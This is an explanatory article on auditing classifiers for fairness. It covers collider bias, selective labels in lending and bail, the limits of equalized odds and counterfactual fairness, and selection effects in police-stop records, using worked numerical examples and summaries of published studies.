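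*The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness* (Saravanakumar, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from causal graphs. If the prediction and the protected variable are each related to Y but unrelated to one another, Y must be a collider between them, and observing Y opens the path. (The paper swaps the formulas for equalized odds and predictive parity, but its argument about the collider uses the right meaning.) A graph alone does not rule out that the probabilities cancel exactly. The algebra shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome, they cannot cancel among both the true cases and the others. The example with three archives showed that they can cancel when the outcome has three values, such as repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting.

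One of the two error rates can still be equal across the groups. Suppose lighter people in group 0 have a 0.1 probability of diabetes, being heavier triples that probability, and belonging to group 1 doubles it. Heavier people in group 1 then have a probability of 0.6. The service invites 75% of the people with diabetes in each group (60 of 80 in group 1 and 30 of 40 in group 0). Among people without diabetes, it invites 33% of group 1 and 44% of group 0. This rule passes a test called equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, but fails equalized odds.

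### Whether the gap is a fault of the rule

The health service's classifier uses only weight, so the gap between 64% and 80% does not show that the service uses ethnicity. The gap arises because members of group 1 often get diabetes at lower weights. The service could close it only by using ethnicity, or another input related to ethnicity or to the disease.

On the other hand, the classifier does miss 40 of the 110 people with diabetes in group 1, or 36%, compared with 10 of 50, or 20%, in group 0. Complete data leave this gap unchanged, whereas the 50-point gap in the benefit agency's files disappeared once the auditor had every claim. The service also invites the heavier people in group 0 but not the lighter people in group 1, although both have the same 40% risk. The gap should count for little in judging whether the service treats people differently because of their ethnicity. It should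 count for a lot in deciding whether to keep the rule, because the rule misses those 40 people even though it doesn't use ethnicity.

Closing the gap would raise the false positive rate in group 1. To find 80% of the patients in that group, the service could also invite 45 of its 100 lighter people, chosen at random, which would find 18 more patients. The service would then invite 73% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, with false positive rates of 63% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. Using only weight and ethnicity, it cannot give group 1 both of group 0's error rates. At a false positive rate of 40%, the highest true positive rate it can reach in group 1 is 67%.

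The service could satisfy equalized odds by inviting about 79% of the heavier people in group 0 and 3% of the lighter ones, while leaving group 1 unchanged. It would then find 32 of group 0's 50 patients instead of 40. If missing a patient is much worse than testing someone needlessly, this change harms group 0 without helping group 1. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) observe in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that a policymaker who values fairness may still choose a rule that is less accurate than it could be.

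All of this assumes that Y records the true outcome. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) considers a tool that predicts whether people will commit another crime. The available Y is whether a crime was reported and prosecuted, which may depend on race (A) even if committing the crime does not. The recorded outcome is then a common effect of the true outcome and A. A gap in error rates could appear because the police overlook more of one group's crimes, even if the tool is no worse at predicting who commits them.

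Anthis and Veitch ask which group measure matches counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. This is stricter than blindness when A affects the inputs, because the inputs would then have been different too. In the diabetes example A has no effect on weight, so the two requirements coincide. The answer depends on the causal graph, and they illustrate it with three kinds of bias:

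- With measurement error, as in the crime example, the matching measure is demographic parity.
- With selection on the label, inclusion in the data depends on Y and A, and the matching measure is equalized odds. Laboratory records are an example, if people who have a disease and people who are better off are both more likely to get tested.
- With selection on predictors, inclusion depends on X and A, and the matching measure is calibration, which for a yes-or-no output is the same as sufficiency.

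They tested this on census income data with a simulated protected variable. They introduced each bias deliberately and built a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair. These were its gaps between the groups:

| Measure | Gap under measurement error | Gap under selection on the label | Gap under selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
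| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

Under each kind of bias, a predictor that is fair by Anthis and Veitch's definition fails two of the three measures. Comparing error rates creates a nine-point gap under measurement error but removes a thirteen-point gap under selection on the label. In the second case, the path between the prediction and A passes through Y and then S. Y is not a collider on that path, so conditioning on Y closes it. So it would be wrong to tell auditors never to condition on the outcome. Anthis and Veitch knew the right graph because they created the biases themselves, but an auditor has to argue that a particular graph is right.

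Conditioning on a consequence of the outcome can also hide a disparity. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model predicts salaries for six equally educated employees. It predicts more than $50,000 for two of the three white employees and one of the three black employees. Where people live depends on both their race and their pay, and the model predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low one for everyone in suburb B. Comparing black and white employees within the same suburb therefore shows no difference. Xu and colleagues recommend controlling for the causes of the outcome but not its effects. This requires deciding which variables are causes, and in their audits they rely on a regulator's policy for that.

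### Outcomes known only for some people

In the diabetes example, everyone with the disease eventually gets a diagnosis. But a bank finds out whether applicants would repay a loan only if it lends them the money. Data like the bank's have selective labels, where a label is a recorded value of Y.

The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), although econometricians had studied selectively observed outcomes for decades. Its main example is bail. Risk assessment tools try to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime, but a court can observe these outcomes only if a judge releases the defendant, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the problem affects most attempts to replace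 human decisions, because the data for judging the new system come from the system it would replace.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge, with similar cases, releases 80. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90, treat the 10 with the highest predicted risk as detained, and compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the people the stricter judge released. The outcomes of all 80 are on record, so the researcher does not have to guess what detained defendants would have done. The method provides little evidence about a model that would release people whom even lenient judges detain.

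Selective labels can make error rates appear to differ between groups when they are the same. Suppose a lender has two groups of 400 applicants. Let X be 1 for applicants with a good credit history, and let U be 1 for those with a relative who would help them in an emergency. The lender cannot see U. X and U are each 1 with probability 1/2, independently of each other and of the group. An applicant would repay (Y = 1) if X or U is 1. A new classifier approves everyone with a good credit history, so D = X. It approves 200 of the 300 applicants in each group who would repay, so the true positive rate is 67% in both groups.

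The only repayment records come from an earlier lender, who approved every applicant except half of those in group 1 with poor credit histories. The records for group 1 therefore contain 200 people with good histories, all of whom repaid, and 100 with poor histories, of whom 50 repaid. The new classifier would have approved 200 of these 250 repayers, or 80%. Group 0's records are complete, so its rate is still 67%. An auditor would find that the classifier favours group 1 by 13 points.

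The earlier lender refused 50 people in group 1 who would have repaid, and the new classifier would have refused them too. They are missing from the records, so the measured rate leaves out the classifier's errors on them. The more of group 1's applicants with poor histories the earlier lender refused, the better the new classifier appears to serve the group. If the earlier lender had approved only a tenth of these applicants, the measured rate would be 95%, and if it had approved none, the rate would be 100%.

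If the earlier lender had refused half of the applicants with poor histories in each group, both measured rates would be 80%. The auditor would correctly find no gap between the groups, but would still be wrong about how many good borrowers the classifier turns away.

Overall accuracy has the same problem. The classifier predicts correctly for 75% of all applicants in each group, but for 83% of those in group 1 with a repayment record. Liu and colleagues note that this matters for the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. A company could document its accuracy carefully and still leave out the people who matter most, those whose outcomes are missing. But they show that incomplete data can sometimes be enough to establish that an existing rule is indefensible. If no possible set of missing outcomes would make the rule defensible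 on both accuracy and demographic parity, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

### Correcting a gap that does not exist

Suppose the new lender believes the audit and wants to equalize the true positive rates. It could refuse a randomly chosen sixth of the applicants in group 1 with good credit histories. The measured rate for group 1 would fall from 80% to 67%, the same as for group 0. But the classifier would now approve only 167 of the 300 people in group 1 who would repay, so the true rate would be 56%. The correction would therefore create an 11-point disadvantage for the group that the earlier lender had already treated worse.

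Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, showed that this can happen under fairly general conditions. They consider a classifier that approves people who score above a threshold, which is set separately for each group so that the true positive rates are equal in the available data. Each group's true positive rate may change when it is measured among everyone instead of only people with records. The gap between the groups in the full population is the difference between their changes. For the lender, the rate falls by 11 points for group 1 and does not change for group 0.

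The direction of the remaining gap depends on what Kallus and Zhou call disparate benefit of the doubt. An earlier lender who gives one group more benefit of the doubt approves more of that group's low-scoring applicants, so the records include more of its members who repaid despite a low score. In the strongest version of the condition, creditworthy people with records score lower than all creditworthy people in one group, on the whole, and higher in the other. This would be unusual, since a sensible lender prefers high scores in both groups. A weaker condition is enough, namely that the records overstate the true positive rate more in one group than in the other across the range of thresholds in use.

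The paper illustrates the weaker condition with 100,000 simulated loan applicants in two equally large groups, one of which has fewer bank accounts and more late payments on average. The earlier lender approves each applicant at random, with a probability equal to the applicant's chance of repaying. Equalizing the true positive rates in the resulting records, at any level from 58% to 95%, leaves the poorer group at a disadvantage among all applicants. The paper summarizes its results as "bias in, bias out", but this lender need not be prejudiced in the usual sense, because its approvals depend on risk, which differs between the groups.

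Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme, under which police officers stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on the records of these stops to predict who was not carrying a weapon, and chose thresholds so that the model targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then used reweighting to estimate the rates for the city's whole population, which were 11% for white people, 14% for black people, 15% for black Hispanic people, 16% for other groups and 20% for white Hispanic people. Equalizing both error rates made the differences smaller, but the rates for innocent people still ranged from 15% to 22%.

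The exact percentages depend on strong assumptions. One is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, officers were no more likely to stop someone who had a weapon than someone who did not. Another is that the people officers stopped resemble others of the same race in the same precinct in everything else the model uses. That includes 30 indicators of why an officer was suspicious, which exist only for people who were stopped. The study is better evidence that error rates equalized within the records can be unequal outside them than of how unequal they were in New York.

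### When the decision-maker produces its own labels

When a lender keeps updating its classifier, its own approvals determine which outcomes it sees. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this problem for repeated decisions that also change the applicants. In its main simulation, people have credit scores from 1 to 10, with starting scores based on real data for black and white Americans. A borrower's score rises by one after repaying a loan and falls by one after defaulting. A rejected applicant's score stays the same, and the lender does not learn whether that person would have repaid.

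Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if a lender measures equal opportunity using only the people it accepted, the measured gap is always zero. The true positive rate among those people is 100% in every group, because the lender accepted all of them. The lender could refuse nearly all the good borrowers in one group without affecting the measurement. Valdrighi and colleagues also prove that equal accuracy across groups among accepted people does not guarantee equal accuracy overall, and that the same is true of the rate of Y = 1.

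An obvious alternative is to guess the missing outcomes. Write r for the share of a group that the lender rejects, and e for the average error of its guesses about them (the predicted repayment rate minus the true one). For the comparison of repayment rates,

gap with guesses filled in = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀),

where the subscripts denote the groups. In the earlier example, 75% of each group would repay, and the old lender rejected a quarter of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Half of the rejected people would have repaid. If the lender guesses 30%, then e₁ is −0.2 and the false gap is 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05. Group 1 appears to have a repayment rate of 70% instead of 75%.

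The same guesses affect equal opportunity by changing the number of people who count as good borrowers. The old lender approved 250 of the 300 people in group 1 who would repay, or 83%. With the guesses filled in, only 280 people appear to be good borrowers, so the rate appears to be 89%. Underestimating how many rejected people would repay therefore makes the lender appear fairer to them. An algorithm designed to reduce the measured gap could do so through such errors, without changing the true gap.

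Valdrighi and colleagues designed a reinforcement learning algorithm, SELLF, to avoid this. A separate model predicts the missing outcomes, and its training data is reweighted to correct for how past approvals selected it. SELLF applies a penalty if the gap, calculated with these predictions filled in, exceeds half of the permitted limit. The other half is a margin for errors in the predictions. A second penalty applies if the accepted and rejected applicants become too different. This makes SELLF more likely to accept some uncertain applicants, whose outcomes can then be observed.

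In the lending simulation, they compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm that optimizes only for profit, and with three algorithms designed to limit disparities but which measure them among accepted people. They also gave one of these three, POCAR, access to everyone's true outcomes. The limit on the gap was 0.05, and each lender started with 1,000 units of money.

| Algorithm | True gap in equal opportunity | Profit |
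|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 625 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 627 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 627 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 630 |
| POCAR with true outcomes | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |

The three fairness algorithms did little better than the one that ignores fairness, and FOCOPS did slightly worse. SELLF met the limit, but it earned only about 39% as much as PPO, so a commercial lender would need a strong reason to adopt it.

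The other results are less impressive. In a bail simulation that compared accuracy between the groups, SELLF's gap was 0.05, against 0.06 to 0.13 for the algorithms without access to the true outcomes. POCAR did worse with the true outcomes (0.08) than without them (0.06), so something besides missing labels must affect the gap. In a school admission simulation that compared the groups' chances of passing an exam, SELLF's gap was 0.12 and PPO's was 0.15, and no algorithm met the limit. When the lending simulation used accuracy instead of equal opportunity, SELLF's gap of 0.07 was larger than PPO's 0.04. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm only once and then ran it ten times, so the averages do not show how much retraining would change the results. The starting populations came from real data, but the rules for how people change were assumptions.

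A policy can also have a small gap without being a good one. In another version of the bail simulation, FOCOPS achieved an equal opportunity gap of zero by granting bail to nobody.

SELLF's theoretical guarantee requires that every kind of applicant it now rejects had some chance of approval in the past. A variant that broke this requirement by rejecting everyone whose approval probability was below 25% still kept the gap at 0.05 in the lending simulation. Historical records can break the requirement far more severely. If the earlier lender had refused everyone in group 1 with a poor credit history, its records would contain no information about how many of them had a relative who would help. The new lender could find out by approving some of them, but it would risk losing money and leaving those who default with worse credit scores.

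## What it guarantees that a rule never reads a variable

None of the classifiers in the examples so far reads A, yet their outputs depend on A in a case archive, a diabetes registry and a set of repayment records. Not reading A is a property of the rule alone, but whether the rule's outputs are independent of A also depends on the population, which selection changes.

### Blind rules and independent outputs

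A rule is blind to a variable A only if changing A alone would not change its output for any possible input. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) counts a classifier as biased if changing only the protected features would change even one of its decisions. If a rule makes random choices, blindness means that changing A alone does not change the probability of any output.

The definition does not depend on how common each input is, so removing cases from a dataset cannot make a blind rule stop being blind. But it can hide a rule's use of A. Suppose A is minority status, and a fraud classifier treats minority claimants more harshly only if they have a lodger. If no claim in the archive involves a lodger, an auditor who reran the archived claims with A switched would see no change in the classifier's output.

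Independence is much easier to break. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that any rule that doesn't give everyone the same output badly violates demographic parity in some population. Such a rule must give one output to somebody in one group and the opposite output to somebody in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, one group's rate of positive outputs is 0% and the other's is 100%. An archive would have this effect if it kept only flagged claims from the minority and only unflagged claims from everyone else. Lechner and colleagues consider a more ordinary cause, which is that the pool of applicants changes between university programmes and from year to year. Nobody can guarantee that a useful rule will satisfy demographic parity unless they know something about who will apply.

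A rule can also satisfy demographic parity while reading A in every case. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) describes a predictor that takes a person's score, subtracts their group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the result has the same distribution in each. A lender that approved everyone with a positive result would approve half of each group, but two applicants with the same score could get different decisions because they belonged to different groups.

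Even without selection, a blind rule can fail demographic parity if it uses what *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls a proxy variable, such as where claimants live.

### When the inputs are independent of A

A blind rule does guarantee independence under one extra condition. Suppose that the output is a fixed function of the inputs, D = f(X), and that X and A are independent among the selected cases. Then D and A are also independent among those cases. To prove this, add up the probabilities of all the inputs that lead to output d:

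P(D = d | A = a, S = 1) = Σ P(X = x | A = a, S = 1), where the sum is over every x with f(x) = d.

X and A are independent among the selected cases, so each term equals P(X = x | S = 1), which does not involve a. The sum is therefore the same for both values of A. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) lists the general version of this result as an axiom of conditional independence called "decomposition".

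The lemma covers every deterministic rule that uses the same inputs. If X has the same distribution in both groups of a lender's applicants, the lender can move its threshold or replace its model without creating a gap in approval rates.

The inputs must be jointly independent of A, so checking each one separately isn't enough. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) describes a game in which a player flips two fair coins and wins a prize if they match. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't change the probability of a win, but knowing both determines the result. If two yes-or-no inputs were related to A in this way, each would be independent of A, yet a rule that flagged cases where they matched would reproduce A exactly.

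The converse of the lemma is false: D and A can be independent among the selected cases when X and A are not. Suppose a lender's records contain 100 applicants from each group, with these credit scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| A = 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The scores depend on A, but a lender that approves scores of 3 and 4 approves 50% of each group. If it later approves only scores of 4, the approval rates become 10% and 40%. An audit that finds equal approval rates therefore does not show that they will stay equal if the threshold changes.

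### Matching cases on their inputs

When the inputs differ between the groups, an auditor might compare only cases with identical inputs. Selection cannot distort this comparison for a deterministic rule, because cases with the same X always have the same D, whichever cases the archive contains. In symbols, D ⊥ A | X, S = 1.

Ordinary d-separation does not show that D and A are independent given X and S. In the graph X → D → S ← A, S is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path D → S ← A, and conditioning on X does not block that path. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013) describes an extended rule that also blocks a path if the conditioning set determines the value of any variable on it. Here X determines D, so the extended rule blocks the path.

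Randomized rules lack this protection. Suppose the benefit agency flags some claims by lottery, and 80 claims have the same inputs, but only 40 of them have a tip. The lottery flags a quarter of the 80, 10 with a tip and 10 without. If the agency keeps a file on every claim that has a flag or a tip, it has files on all 40 claims with a tip but only the 10 flagged claims without one. The flag rate in the files is therefore 25% with a tip and 100% without, even though the classifier could not distinguish these claims.

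A deterministic rule would have flagged all 80 claims or none. If it flagged all, both flag rates would be 100%. If it flagged none, the archive would hold 40 claims with a tip and none without, so there would be nothing to compare.

*Testing discrimination in practice* describes a common statistical test of whether a decision-maker used a protected variable. The analyst uses regression to check whether the other variables can account for the decisions and, if they cannot, concludes that the decision-maker used the protected one. The chapter calls the test brittle because a rich set of other variables can reconstruct the protected one. A rule that uses A may then pass. Selection on a randomized output causes the opposite error, in which a rule that never reads A fails.

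A deterministic rule can fail in the same way if the auditor lacks one of its inputs. Suppose the classifier uses the hour a claim arrived, but the files omit it. Claims that look identical to the auditor then have different flags. Grouping ages into bands or overlooking a software update that changed the rule could also cause this. If the agency has kept the missing input or the lottery draw, the auditor can match on that as well.

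### Selection before and after the decision

In the benefit agency, selection happens after the classifier has judged every claim. It can also happen earlier, when people decide whether to apply. Suppose a lender approves exactly those applicants who have a good credit history, so D = X. There are 400 potential applicants, 100 for each combination of X and A. Everyone with a good history applies, but people with poor histories apply only if A = 1, perhaps because a community organisation encourages all its members to try.

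The lender receives 200 applications from people with A = 1 and approves 100 of them, or 50%. It receives 100 applications from people with A = 0 and approves them all. These are the same percentages as in the agency's 300 files, but adding the agency's decisions on the 100 missing claims would remove the gap in its files. The lender made no decision about the 100 people who stayed away, so the gap among its applicants is real and better record-keeping would not remove it.

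The gap is still no evidence that the lender reads A. In both groups, the lender approves every applicant with a good history and rejects every applicant with a poor one. Among all 400 people, half of each group gets a loan. An auditor who cares about access to credit in the whole community would find the groups equal, while one who cares about how applicants fare would find that everyone the lender rejected has A = 1. If a rejection harms applicants, perhaps by marking their credit records, it harms only people in that group.

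Matching on inputs also works for a randomized rule if selection comes before the decision. Suppose the lender randomly approves 80% of applicants with good histories and 20% of those with poor ones. The overall approval rates are then 50% for A = 1 and 80% for A = 0, but among applicants with good histories the rate is 80% in both groups. People chose whether to apply before the random draw, so their choice could not depend on its result. Their choice would depend on the result if a website let them preview the lender's decision and some of them applied only after seeing a yes.

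The auditor still needs to know X. A well-known dispute about this concerns 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The original analysis compared men and women who had applied to the same department, found no significant differences, and concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) take up William Kruskal's objection that an unrecorded trait might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Choosing a department would then be a form of selection before the decision, and comparing men and women within departments could create a gap or hide a real one.

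Bhadane and colleagues propose a test that allows for a hidden trait of this kind, using inequalities that Judea Pearl derived in 1995. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department d,

P(applies to d and gets in | man) + P(applies to d and is turned down | woman) ≤ 1,

and the same holds with the sexes swapped. The reasoning assumes that the hidden trait is equally common among men and women. A committee that ignores sex would admit a certain share of either sex if they all applied to d, and would turn down the rest. The men who apply and get in cannot exceed the share it would admit, and the women who apply and don't get in cannot exceed the share it would turn down. Those two shares add up to 1.

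The test is weak for a university with 101 departments, because the inequality can fail only if the share of men who apply to a department and the share of women who apply there add up to more than 1, and no Berkeley department was nearly that popular. Bhadane and colleagues also set aside the possibility that the applicants were a selected group, in which case the trait might not be equally common among the men and women in the data.

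### Three questions for an audit

An auditor who finds a gap may want to know any of three things:

- Does the rule use A?
- Do groups in the target population receive different outcomes?
- Would this person's outcome change if A changed?

An auditor can find out whether a rule uses A by reading its code or by running it on pairs of inputs that differ only in A. Xu and colleagues describe such paired inputs as a simulation of American hiring tests, in which pairs of equally qualified people apply for the same job. *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses one study of this type, in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers wrote the résumés themselves, so the comparison did not depend on who usually applies.

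To determine whether groups in the target population receive different outcomes, an auditor needs either outcomes for that population or enough knowledge of the retention probabilities to work back from the selected cases. The auditor does not need access to the rule.

The question about a particular person is the hardest, because nobody can observe the same person with both values of A, and it can also be ambiguous. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, discuss a model that predicts how well applicants would do at an American law school. For a male applicant, the question could be about what would have happened if he had been born female. He might then have had different grades or never have applied, especially in the 1950s. The question could also be about changing his sex only at the moment of application and leaving his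 grades alone. We can answer that version by switching A in the input, which is the test for blindness again.

The two readings can lead to different answers for the lender's applicants with poor credit histories. Suppose A has no effect on credit history. If such an applicant changed A from 1 to 0 on the form, the lender would still reject the application. If the same person had always belonged to the other group, they would not have applied, so the lender would not have rejected them.

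The lender's classifier would give the same output in either case, so it satisfies counterfactual fairness, but its approval rates among applicants are 50% and 100%. Fawkes and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that A is as good as random in the general population, which they consider reasonable for sex at birth but not for race. Under this assumption, counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity among the selected cases only if changing A would multiply everyone's chance of selection by the same factor. This is close to the product condition under which selection leaves D and A independent.

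Most methods for achieving counterfactual fairness rely on that condition, which can be plainly false. The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, includes everyone in the 1994 US census who met certain criteria, such as working some hours and earning more than $100. Women were about 48% as likely as men to be in it. If the condition held, no woman could have had more than a 48% chance of inclusion, but any woman who met the criteria was certain to be included.

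Relying on the condition when it is false can also produce unfair predictions. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves the time they can study. Someone who gets good enough grades to apply despite this would probably have been an exceptional candidate without the disability. The usual methods would treat them as an average applicant without the disability.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are nearly equivalent, which would let an auditor answer the question about individuals by comparing groups. Silva disproves this with the predictor that compares people with their own group's average. Suppose a man scores one standard deviation above the average for men. The predictor is counterfactually fair to him only if, had he been a woman, he would have scored one standard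 deviation above the average for women. If the correlation between people's scores as men and their scores as women is 0.5, the best guess is that he would have scored only half a standard deviation above the women's average. Nobody has both scores, so even complete data on the population cannot reveal the correlation.

An auditor who doesn't know the full causal model may still be able to narrow down the answer. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses observational data to calculate upper and lower bounds on measures of counterfactual fairness. The paper applies it to COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

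## Audits that use records created by an earlier decision

Auditors often use records created by an earlier decision, such as opening a file, hiring an applicant or stopping a pedestrian. If that decision depended on A, the records can hide a real disparity in the decision under audit or show one that does not exist in the population.

### Hidden and invented disparities

Suppose the benefit agency's classifier flags 200 of 400 claims from the minority (A = 1) and 100 of 400 claims from everyone else. Caseworkers distrust the minority and open files on half of its flagged claims and half of its unflagged ones, so p(1,1) and p(0,1) are both 0.5. For everyone else, they open files on 60% of flagged claims and 20% of unflagged ones, so p(1,0) = 0.6 and p(0,0) = 0.2.

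| | Flagged | Not flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, all claims | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| A = 1, claims with files | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A = 0, all claims | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| A = 0, claims with files | 60 | 60 | 50% |

An auditor who has only the files finds a flag rate of 50% in both groups, although the classifier flags the minority twice as often. The odds ratio among all claims is 3 and the selection factor is 1/3, so they cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation would also mislead the auditor. If caseworkers opened files on 30% of the unflagged claims from the majority, the gap in the files would be 10 points instead of the true 25. The auditor could recover the true rates from the four retention probabilities, but can't determine those probabilities from the files alone.

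Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua describe the opposite problem in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*. A company trains a hiring system on data that come mostly from labour union records. Liberals are more likely than conservatives to join a union, and people who get the job are more likely to join than people who don't. In the records, therefore, a smaller proportion of liberals than conservatives got the job, which could look like discrimination against liberals.

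The paper gives no figures, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose 200 liberals and 200 conservatives apply, and the employer hires half of each group. Among the liberals, 80 of those hired and 60 of those rejected join the union, so 57% of the liberals in the union records got the job. Among the conservatives, 40 of those hired and 10 of those rejected join, so the figure is 80%. The selection factor is again 1/3, but here it creates a disparity instead of hiding one.

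### Police stops and the use of force

The best-studied dispute about such records concerns the police. Officers record the people they stop, but usually not the people they see and leave alone. To measure racial bias in the use of force, researchers had often compared stopped civilians of different races, adjusting for the circumstances of the stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argued in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this comparison is misleading if race also affects whom officers stop.

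Let A = 1 mean that a civilian belongs to a racial minority, S = 1 that an officer stops them, and D = 1 that the officer uses force. An officer's suspicion can affect both the stop and the force, and it rarely appears reliably in the records. The stop is then a collider between race and suspicion. Suppose officers see 200 minority civilians and 200 white civilians, and half of each group are committing an assault while the other half are jaywalking:

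| | Encounters | Stops | Uses of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, assault | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Minority, jaywalking | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| White, assault | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| White, jaywalking | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Officers used force against minority civilians more often than against white civilians for the same behaviour. But because they also stopped minority civilians for behaviour they ignored in white civilians, the stop records show a lower rate of force against minority civilians (60 of 200, or 30%) than against white civilians (40 of 100, or 40%). These rates make the officers appear biased against white people.

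Knox and colleagues define the effect of race by imagining that a comparable person of another race replaces the civilian in an encounter, while the place, time and conduct stay the same. This definition avoids the question of what it would mean to change one person's race. It also leaves out anything that happened before the encounter, such as a decision to send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods.

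Their method makes four assumptions:

- Officers use force only against people they stop, and the records include every use of force.
- Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- For a civilian of a given race, force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.
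- Among encounters with the same recorded circumstances, race is as good as random.

The last assumption is strong because it requires the records to capture any relevant differences between officers' encounters with each group. Knox and colleagues argue that the usual comparison fails even if this assumption is true.

Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In the example, ρ is 0.5. For these stops, a white civilian would have faced no force at all. For the others, a white civilian would have faced force at the rate found among recorded white stops. The effect of race among minority stops is therefore

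P(D = 1 | A = 1, S = 1) − (1 − ρ) × P(D = 1 | A = 0, S = 1).

In the example this is 30% − 0.5 × 40%, or 10 percentage points. The usual comparison leaves out the factor (1 − ρ), which is the same as assuming that officers never discriminate when they make stops. Whenever ρ is above zero and officers use some force against white civilians, the usual comparison understates the effect.

To average over all 300 stops, an analyst must also estimate how officers would have treated the white civilians they stopped if those civilians had been minorities. This depends on how often officers use force against minority civilians who commit assault, and the records might not separate assaults from jaywalking. If force is at least as likely in assaults as in jaywalking, that rate must be between 30%, the average for all minority stops, and 60%, the rate if all 60 uses of force occurred during assaults.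 The average effect of race is then between 3 and 13 percentage points. The true value is 10, but the records contain nothing that would narrow the range.

### Handcuffs in New York

Knox and colleagues applied their method to about five million stops from New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had already studied these records using the usual approach of comparing stopped civilians. That approach attributes about 10,000 handcuffings of Black and Hispanic civilians to racial bias, while the corrected estimate is about 56,000. It also suggests that about 10% of the 779,894 recorded uses of force of any kind against these two groups would not have happened to white civilians, compared with 39% after the correction.

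Analysts cannot determine ρ from the records, so the correction relies on estimates from other research. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss compared stops with earlier arrests for each race, type of crime and precinct. Knox and colleagues used those results to calculate that ρ was about 0.32 for Black civilians and 0.35 for Hispanic civilians.

Another estimate uses how often stops uncovered evidence of the suspected crime. Goel, Rao and Shroff found rates of 3.8% for white suspects and 2.5% for Black suspects in similar situations. Suppose that the stops officers would have made regardless of race uncover evidence 3.8% of the time for both groups. If the other stops of Black suspects never uncovered evidence, they would make up 1 − 2.5/3.8, or 34%, of all stops of Black suspects. If some of them did, the share would be higher.

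The results depend heavily on the two estimates, which are close but both come from police data. The correction is proportional to ρ, so if ρ were half as large, the 39% would fall to about 25%, still well above the uncorrected 10%.

In a *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox and colleagues reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one table's estimates for Black civilians. They describe the resulting changes as slight. For handcuffing, the table gave a lower bound of 16.6 extra cases per 1,000 stops. This bound rises linearly with ρ, so the intended value of 0.32 gives about 15.5, the figure in the article's text. The usual comparison gives 3.9. An *Erratum* corrects the article's statement that officers pushed Hispanic civilians against a wall because of their ethnicity at least 26 times per 1,000 stops. The lower bound in the article's table is 22.

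The reanalysis also found a selection problem that Fryer had introduced himself. When he studied force above a given level of severity, he dropped every stop in which officers had used a lower level of force. In the analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 21.5% of all stops and 99.8% of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues put these stops back and counted them as cases without force at that level.

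### Discrimination by a second decision-maker

The argument seems to undermine many other studies. For example, prosecutors decide whether to charge people whom the police have arrested, and the police may have discriminated in making those arrests. If selection by the police makes arrested people of different races incomparable, it might be impossible to detect discrimination by prosecutors from arrest records.

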